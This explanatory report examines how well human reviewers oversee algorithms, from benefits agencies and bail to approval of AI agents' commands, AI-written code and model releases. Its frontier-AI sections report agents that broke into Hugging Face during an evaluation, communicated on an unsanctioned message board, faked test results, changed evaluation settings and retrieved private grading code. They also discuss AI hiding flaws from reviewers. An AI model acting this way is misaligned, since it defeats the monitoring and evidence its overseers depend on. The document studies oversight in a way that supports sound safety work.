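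The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it expected no agreement. The withdrawal probably made little difference to people claiming over reviewed decisions, since the directive would have excluded many of their cases. These claimants still depend largely on national liability rules, which often require them to prove both fault and causation.

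The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer's liability for a defect is not reduced when someone else, such as a careless reviewer, also contributed to the harm. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so it usually wouldn't cover a wrongly refused benefit or a night in a cell.

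## What could make oversight work, or replace it?

Liability rules settle who pays after a mistake. To prevent mistakes, an agency can change how reviewers work, or lawmakers can set stricter rules on whether the agency may use an algorithm.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers usually see the algorithm's answer first and then confirm or change it. Prison officials in Catalonia do this with RisCanvi, which estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), officials disagree with the system 3.2 percent of the time, although only about 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend.

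Agudo and colleagues tested whether the timing of an AI's advice affects people's judgments. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Some participants saw the AI's assessment before making their own, and the others saw it afterwards. Across both experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

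The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three techniques for forcing people to think before accepting advice failed to reduce the bias the AI introduced. Judging first can also make people reluctant to change their minds, which is a drawback if the algorithm is more accurate than they are. That reluctance may be one reason the algorithm had so little influence in Grgić-Hlača and co-authors' experiment, in which people made their own predictions first.

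The main drawback is time, because the official has to work through the case as if there were no algorithm. Users also dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the designs that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones that frustrated people. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a quicker method, a compulsory ten-second pause after the advice appeared, used only when a user's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate. It would probably help a benefits official less, because nobody can read a claimant's file in ten seconds.

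### Planting known errors

Many airports already continuously test the officers who review X-rays of luggage. Real bombs are so rare that these officers get almost no practice at finding them, and people are worse at detecting things they seldom see. The airports therefore use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and gives officers feedback on their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88 percent at one European airport. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

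The fakes have to be convincing, or officers may learn to spot fakes instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images, and 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

A benefits agency could test its reviewers by planting a file in which the payslips contradict the software's income figure. The ICO's *Human review* suggests a similar exercise, which it calls "mystery shopping". To apply the break-even condition, the agency must count how often reviewers override correct recommendations as well as how often they catch planted errors, because a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would catch every planted error.

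Planted errors also test only for mistakes that the agency recognises as mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency would probably not have planted files with averaged wages, because it thought averaging was correct.

### Workload, second reviewers and written reasons

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, a ban on combining review with other tasks, and rest periods after demanding decisions.

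In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not measure how many more errors people would catch with more time.

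Giving reviewers more time is expensive. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, an agency that handles 1,000 claims a day needs about 29 reviewers working seven hours each. At one minute per claim, it would need only three. Reviewers must also know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence about specific faults.

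A second reviewer can check the first one's decision or judge the case independently. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that independent judgments avoid bias from the first reviewer's opinion. They also double the work, so the EDPS's checklist reserves them for decisions with serious consequences. The checklist also includes recording how often reviewers disagree. That rate is useful even when nobody knows which reviewer was right, because if two officials disagree about one file in four, the outcome depends heavily on who receives the file.

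Written reasons let a supervisor or court examine an override later. But if only overrides require a reason, agreeing is easier, as Polish job counsellors found. Requiring reasons for agreement as well removes the imbalance, but takes more time and may produce stock phrases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding should not damage the career of a reviewer whose managers measure speed. There is little evidence on how well requiring written reasons works, and Green lists it among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

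### Reviewing only uncertain cases

An agency could save money by sending people only the cases in which the algorithm is unsure. How much it saves depends on how well the algorithm's uncertainty matches its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. An agency that compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference in staffing costs.

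Mistakes that the software doesn't flag as uncertain may go unreviewed, as with the low-scoring job applicants in the ICO's findings on recruitment. A faulty rule such as Robodebt's income averaging can produce a definite answer every time, so the software would never flag those answers as uncertain.

Checking a random sample of high-confidence decisions would help the agency find such faults. However, the EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors only after decisions have taken effect, and errors in cases outside the sample may never be corrected.

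### Green's two stages

These measures can make reviewers better at judging cases, but most don't let anyone question whether the agency should use the system. Baum and Laux distinguish between judging whether one decision was acceptable and judging whether the limits on a system's future decisions are adequate. Green wants lawmakers to focus on the second, which he calls institutional oversight.

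In the first stage of Green's proposal, the agency must justify the algorithm in writing. It first checks whether the proposed use crosses a "red line", meaning that no amount of accuracy or review could make it acceptable. Green puts police facial recognition in this category, though many governments would not. If the use is permissible, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, applying a stricter standard when the stakes are higher. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the specific task, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code, data and development.

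| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green proposes laboratory experiments, first with laypeople, because they are quick and cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who would do the job. He would presume that human review is ineffective until the agency proves otherwise, and would require monitoring after launch. None of the policies in his survey required testing people and the algorithm together before adoption.

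In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the algorithm can be used. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires a public meeting and then city council approval for departments' surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which the agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how it took them into account.

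The proposal's weakest part is its reliance on laboratory tests. Child protection belongs in the lower right cell of the table if the score is trustworthy, so Green would want evidence of a benefit first. Colorado's trial provided some evidence, but only by using the tool on real families, because a laboratory experiment can't show whether fewer children end up in hospital. A small, closely monitored trial would sometimes be a better condition for approval.

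### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux's proposal, which the EDPS summarises, borrows from a theory of democracy. On this theory, people can trust a government partly because its institutions, such as courts and fixed terms of office, allow for officials who fail or abuse their power. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust" and applies it to the people who oversee AI:

- Organisations must justify the system and its goals in a detailed report.
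- Auditors and members of review panels rotate or serve limited terms.
- Several people or bodies share oversight decisions.
- Each oversight body has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge failures in court.
- Organisations disclose how human review works and publish the results of tests.

Green's tests mainly address whether reviewers can do the job. Laux also plans for overseers with bad incentives, such as an auditor who goes easy on an agency hoping to be hired again. Rotating auditors reduces that temptation, but each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. Laux accepts that his principles would not guarantee risk-free systems. The EDPS adds that the principles may not work in an organisation whose own norms are biased.

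### Can assessments and audits become formalities?

Green's criticism of human review also applies to his own remedy, because an impact assessment or an audit certificate can reassure the public without correcting anything.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which sets the impact levels described earlier, is a questionnaire that departments complete themselves. Departments earn points for safeguards, such as letting people override the system's decisions. If they earn at least 80 percent of the available safeguard points, the tool reduces the system's risk score by 15 percent. A system with 55 percent of the maximum risk score would drop to about 47 percent, which moves it from level III to level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement. So promising an override can help a department avoid having to let a human make the final decision. Departments must publish their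 results, which at least lets outsiders challenge the answers.

Publishing information about automated systems helps the public object to them only if agencies take part. The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only 5 percent of the 433 AI systems it had counted in central government were in the register, though some of the systems were still experiments.

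British employers have had similar problems with the assessments that data protection law requires. The ICO found that many of these assessments lacked detail, according to Chambers' legal commentary *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

Outside experts need access and power as well as skill. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than predicted. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

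An audit can also measure too little. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That rate is a reason to investigate further, but auditors could not tell whether officers were deferring too much without knowing how often the recommendations were wrong.

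A good audit of a benefits system takes statisticians, lawyers who know the benefit rules, and access to complete files. Few small agencies have all of these. A national body could test a tool once for many agencies, but it would still have to check each office's caseload and training, since these affect how well staff review the tool's output.

Public approval also has limits. Dutch politicians had demanded a tougher approach to benefit fraud, so a vote might well have approved the childcare benefits model. Courts would still have to protect people whom the majority is willing to treat harshly. Robodebt supports Green's proposal better, because a duty to publish a justification might have exposed the government lawyers' early warning, unless the department had left it out.

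### A procedure for a benefits agency

Institutional oversight requires evidence about reviewers, and testing reviewers is useful only if someone has the power to act on the results. The following example, with invented figures, shows how an agency could combine institutional oversight with such tests when it wants software to recommend whether to grant or refuse housing benefit.

1. Independent lawyers check that the software's rules match the law. This comes first because an accuracy test is worthless if it treats an unlawful rule as the right answer.
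2. The agency takes 1,000 closed claims. A panel of experienced officials and a benefits lawyer works out the right answer to each from the full file, without seeing the software's recommendation or the original decision.
3. The agency runs the software on all the claims. One group of officials decides the same claims unaided, and another decides them with the software's recommendations, both at the normal pace of work.

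| Who decides | Wrongly refused | Wrongly granted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Officials alone | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Officials with software | 25 | 42 | 67 |

In this example, officials caught 60 of the software's 100 errors and wrongly overrode 27 of its 900 correct recommendations. Officials and software together made fewer errors than either alone, so the agency has a case for using both. If officials alone had made the fewest errors, accuracy would be no reason to buy the software. If the software alone had made the fewest, the agency might still want officials to hear claimants and give reasons, but it couldn't say that they improved accuracy.

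Before the test, the agency also requires reviewers to catch at least 50 percent of wrong recommendations and override no more than 5 percent of correct ones. At exactly those rates, they would fix 50 errors and create 45, so review would be slightly better than none. If an update later halved the software's errors to 50, reviewers with the same rates would fix 25 errors and create about 48, so the agency has to recalculate these limits after every update.

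The agency then publishes the results and limits, and an elected council votes on whether to allow the system. Once the system is running, an outside auditor adds 600 fictional claims to the caseload each quarter, 200 with wrong recommendations and 400 with correct ones. If reviewers' true detection rate is 60 percent, a test with 200 errors will usually estimate it to within seven points. With only 20 errors, the estimate could easily be off by 20 points. At 12 minutes per claim, the test takes 120 hours of staff time a quarter.

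The auditor also rechecks a random sample of real decisions to look for kinds of error that the planted cases don't cover. The sample includes refusals that the software recommended with high confidence and the official thought obvious. For a random tenth of claims, officials record a decision before they see the software's recommendation, so the agency can track how well they decide unaided.

For some decisions, such as whether to investigate a claimant for fraud, closed files may not show what the right decision was. The agency could then choose at random the cases in which officials see the recommendation, using the method that Ben-Michael and colleagues applied to bail. Claimants must not learn whether the official saw a recommendation in their case, because that might change their behaviour.

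If the detection rate falls below 50 percent, or wrongful overrides rise above 5 percent, the agency stops using the software and the auditor re-examines the refusals made since the last successful test. Officials go back to deciding claims unaided, which is possible only if the agency has kept enough trained staff. The ICO recommends such a fallback. Retraining a few reviewers, as airports do, would not be enough, because 200 planted errors shared among 20 reviewers gives only ten each, too few to show who is at fault. The cause may also be the workload or how the software presents its recommendations.

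An agency that has already budgeted for the savings will be tempted to plant obvious errors in the fictional claims, or to lower the limits after a bad result. The auditor should therefore write those claims, and the council's approval should lapse automatically when the agency misses a limit.

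## What does this record imply for human sign-off on advanced AI?

AI developers face a version of the benefits agency's problem. Their systems now run commands, write software and carry out research, and one common proposal for keeping them safe is human sign-off, in which a person, perhaps helped by another AI, must approve an action or a release before it goes ahead. In 2024, scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote this statement in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and argue that approving AI-written work means nothing if the approver doesn't understand the work.

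A user can approve an AI's actions one at a time, an engineer can review code it wrote before that code goes into a product, and executives can decide whether to release a new model. These jobs differ in how often they come up and in what the person can check, so people could be useless at one and good at another.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent works through a task in many small steps, such as opening files and running commands. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

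Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the tool's permission requests. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are safe. Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a request, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

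Anthropic also tested people with planted dangers, as airports test baggage screeners. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that assesses each action before it runs, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

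The published counts make it possible to work out what the testers would have added to the automated check.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the check caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. So people and software tended to miss the same commands, and anyone who assumed that their errors were independent would overestimate the benefit of having both.

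Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. The company also didn't report how often the testers or the automated check rejected safe commands, and the break-even condition can't be applied without those rates. But wrongly blocking a command usually wastes only some time, so an automated check could be worthwhile even with many false alarms.

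Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

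In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. They may reject a plan because it is dangerous or just because they prefer another approach. But they know what they want done and can compare the plan with that, much as Colorado's social workers could draw on the new allegation they had heard. Users have far less information for judging a single command in the middle of a long task. The experiment tested only single commands, so it doesn't show how often people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

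### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the change joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests. The developers reached the target in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

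| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 a year later, while the number of people reviewing them grew only by a factor of 1.5. Based on these percentages, the number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, so the reviewers were doing more work than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

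Many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. In some cases, the reviewer may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, but no one can tell from the company's records which approvals were careful and which were rubber stamps.

The loss of human review had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught little, or the AI reviewers were good replacements. Problems may also not have surfaced yet, since He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would probably also miss a flaw that an AI had deliberately hidden.

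Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 percent of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This can help them review more code, but a reviewer who reads only an AI's summary can't notice what the summary leaves out. If similar models wrote the code and the summary, they may also miss the same problems.

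AI companies also rely on AI-written code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

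They propose "comprehension audits" to find out whether anyone understands a given piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models. An auditor picks the work and questions the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. Each important aspect must have at least one person who can explain it. If nobody can, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on that work until someone can.

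If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99). If one in 20 would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. The audits would test whether teams understand their systems, which approval records can't show, but the proposal is untested. A team could also understand a system well enough to pass the audit and still approve code with a hidden flaw. Planting errors in the code would test more directly whether teams notice flaws.

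### Deciding whether to release a model

Release decisions involve senior people, written evidence and far more time than a permission request. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance.

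The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses similar risks anyway. Requiring this additional approval is sensible because any company could use that argument to justify almost any release.

The trust can request an outside review. Otherwise, the company must arrange one only when a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the executives have decided. A yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

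Commitments to refuse a release have also become weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place. The current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the model is safe.

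Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The previous month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

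OpenAI's response shows that senior decision-makers can stop work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement from that August, the company described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. But the decision came after a break-in. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That rating calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't rule out a release.

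Nobody can calculate a detection rate for these decisions, because there are too few of them and they are subject to a version of the selective labels problem that affects bail. Outcomes can be observed only for models that are released, so nobody learns what a withheld model would have done.

### What carries over from public agencies

Volume and time pressure are the problems that apply most clearly to advanced AI. Polish counsellors had about five minutes per interview, and software reviewers now have twice as many pull requests each. Both groups mostly responded by approving. Agents can make the problem much worse because they can exchange more messages than any team of people could approve. In its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

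Reviewers may also be less capable than the system they check. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, when an AI outperformed people working alone, combining the two usually produced worse results than the AI alone. AI companies intend their models to keep improving, so a reviewer who improves results this year may not do so next year, which is a reason to repeat any test of reviewers with each new model. People may remain useful longest in reviewing things like plans, where the question is what they want, because they know that better than the AI does.

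Users also risk being blamed for actions they had little control over. A user who approves a destructive command after 50 harmless ones has formally authorised it, and could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally is reasonable, since such changes are rarer and a person can give each one more attention. But if the user misses something, the advice makes it easy to blame them for a mistake that most of Anthropic's testers also made.

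Finally, mentioning human approval can reassure outsiders without evidence. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether a claim about a "human in the loop" refers to training or to decisions. People who rate a model's answers during training form a feedback loop meant to improve the model, but they don't oversee what it does after release. A company could truthfully advertise thousands of human raters while nobody checks its agents' actions.

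### How frontier AI differs

Some differences make sign-off more promising here than in a welfare office. Code can be tested automatically, and a company can often undo a bad change in minutes. Engineers can usually agree that a command deletes a database, while Polish law never defined which profile a person belonged in. Measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous commands also takes little effort. Anthropic altered only the text that testers saw, so no dangerous command could run, and each tester's response was available at once. To run a similar test, a benefits agency has to write convincing fictional claims, and a parole board may wait years to learn whether it was right.

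Executives who decide on a release can also take weeks, call in experts and demand more evidence, so they are closer to Colorado's teams than to a clerk with ten seconds per file. But their incentives are worse than a social worker's, who gains nothing from leaving a child in danger, because they may lose revenue and customers if they delay a model. Michigan's officials, under financial pressure, also found it hard to question a system that was expected to save money.

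Two other differences count against sign-off. The first is that an advanced AI may mislead its reviewer. A risk score can be wrong, but it doesn't change because someone is checking it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. In that case, Anthropic calls for considering that much of the key evidence may be suspect.

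Bodkin and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems have already left work incomplete, faked test results or got around controls. OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), reported that in July five of its agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An executive who approves a release based on evaluation results has to trust that no model has altered them.

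Testing reviewers with planted errors may not show how well they would catch flaws that an AI had designed to look harmless. Reviewers might, for example, catch 60 percent of planted flaws that resemble ordinary mistakes but far fewer of the disguised ones. Testers could plant disguised flaws as well, but only the kinds they think of.

The second difference is that some errors can't be undone. A government can later pay a benefit it wrongly refused, although the family may have suffered in the meantime. A developer can't recall a model once others have copied it, or retrieve secrets that an agent has published. The average detection rate is a reasonable guide for reversible errors, but the chance that even one error gets through matters more when errors are irreversible. If the safeguards together stop 99 percent of dangerous actions and agents attempt 100 of them, the chance that at least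 one succeeds is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100), assuming the attempts are independent.

### False comfort or a useful layer?

One conclusion from this record is that sign-off gives false comfort. People miss most of the dangerous commands even in a test designed to be fair to them, they read a shrinking share of the code they are responsible for, and they may approve research they can't explain. Meanwhile, their approval makes companies, regulators and users less worried. If a company relaxes its other precautions because a person approves everything, it could end up less safe than with no approval at all. This is Green's criticism of government algorithms, and there is some direct evidence for each part of it in frontier AI, except that we don't know whether companies relax other precautions because of human sign-off.

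The other conclusion is that sign-off is worth keeping as one layer among several, so long as someone measures what it catches. Even if it catches only one in ten of the dangerous actions that the other layers miss, it prevents a tenth of the remaining harm, and when that harm is irreversible, this could justify a great deal of tedious work. Requiring approval also slows things down, which gives people a chance to notice trouble and stop.

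The two sides disagree more about what companies will do with the evidence than about the evidence itself. People who expect companies to publish honest detection rates and act on them have reason to keep sign-off, while those who expect companies to advertise the approval without measuring detection rates have reason to think sign-off does harm.

A safeguard's usefulness depends on how many errors it catches that the other safeguards miss. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6 percent of dangerous commands overall but only 6 of the 116 that got past the automated check. With so few cases, the true rate for that second group could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. On that evidence, asking users to approve every command adds little to a good automated check, and the constant requests may tire them out before an important one arrives. The same test could show whether people do better when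 they review whole plans, or only the few actions that an automated check flags as doubtful.

Release decisions are too rare for that approach, but a company could test the process that leads up to them. For example, it could give its safety reviewers a risk report with a planted flaw, such as an evaluation the model could have recognised as a test, and see whether they object before the executives sign.

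### Laws that put duties on the developer

American states have mostly regulated the companies that build advanced AI, not the people who approve its outputs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

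Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

These duties are closer to institutional oversight than to a human oversight mandate, because they apply to the organisation that controls the system. They are still weaker than what Green proposes for governments. A developer has to publish its framework, but the public doesn't vote on it, and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Companies also had a large influence on the approach. GovAI notes that their voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the California and New York laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its existing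 practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Some outside scrutiny has begun before the law requires it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the findings. Because it is voluntary, OpenAI could presumably end it if the findings became awkward. Illinois's requirement has the advantage of being legally binding.

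The effect of the Illinois audits will depend on what auditors examine. If a company's framework requires only that staff review an agent's important actions, an auditor could confirm that the reviews took place without learning whether they caught anything. An auditor could test a minimum detection rate, if the framework set one, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.
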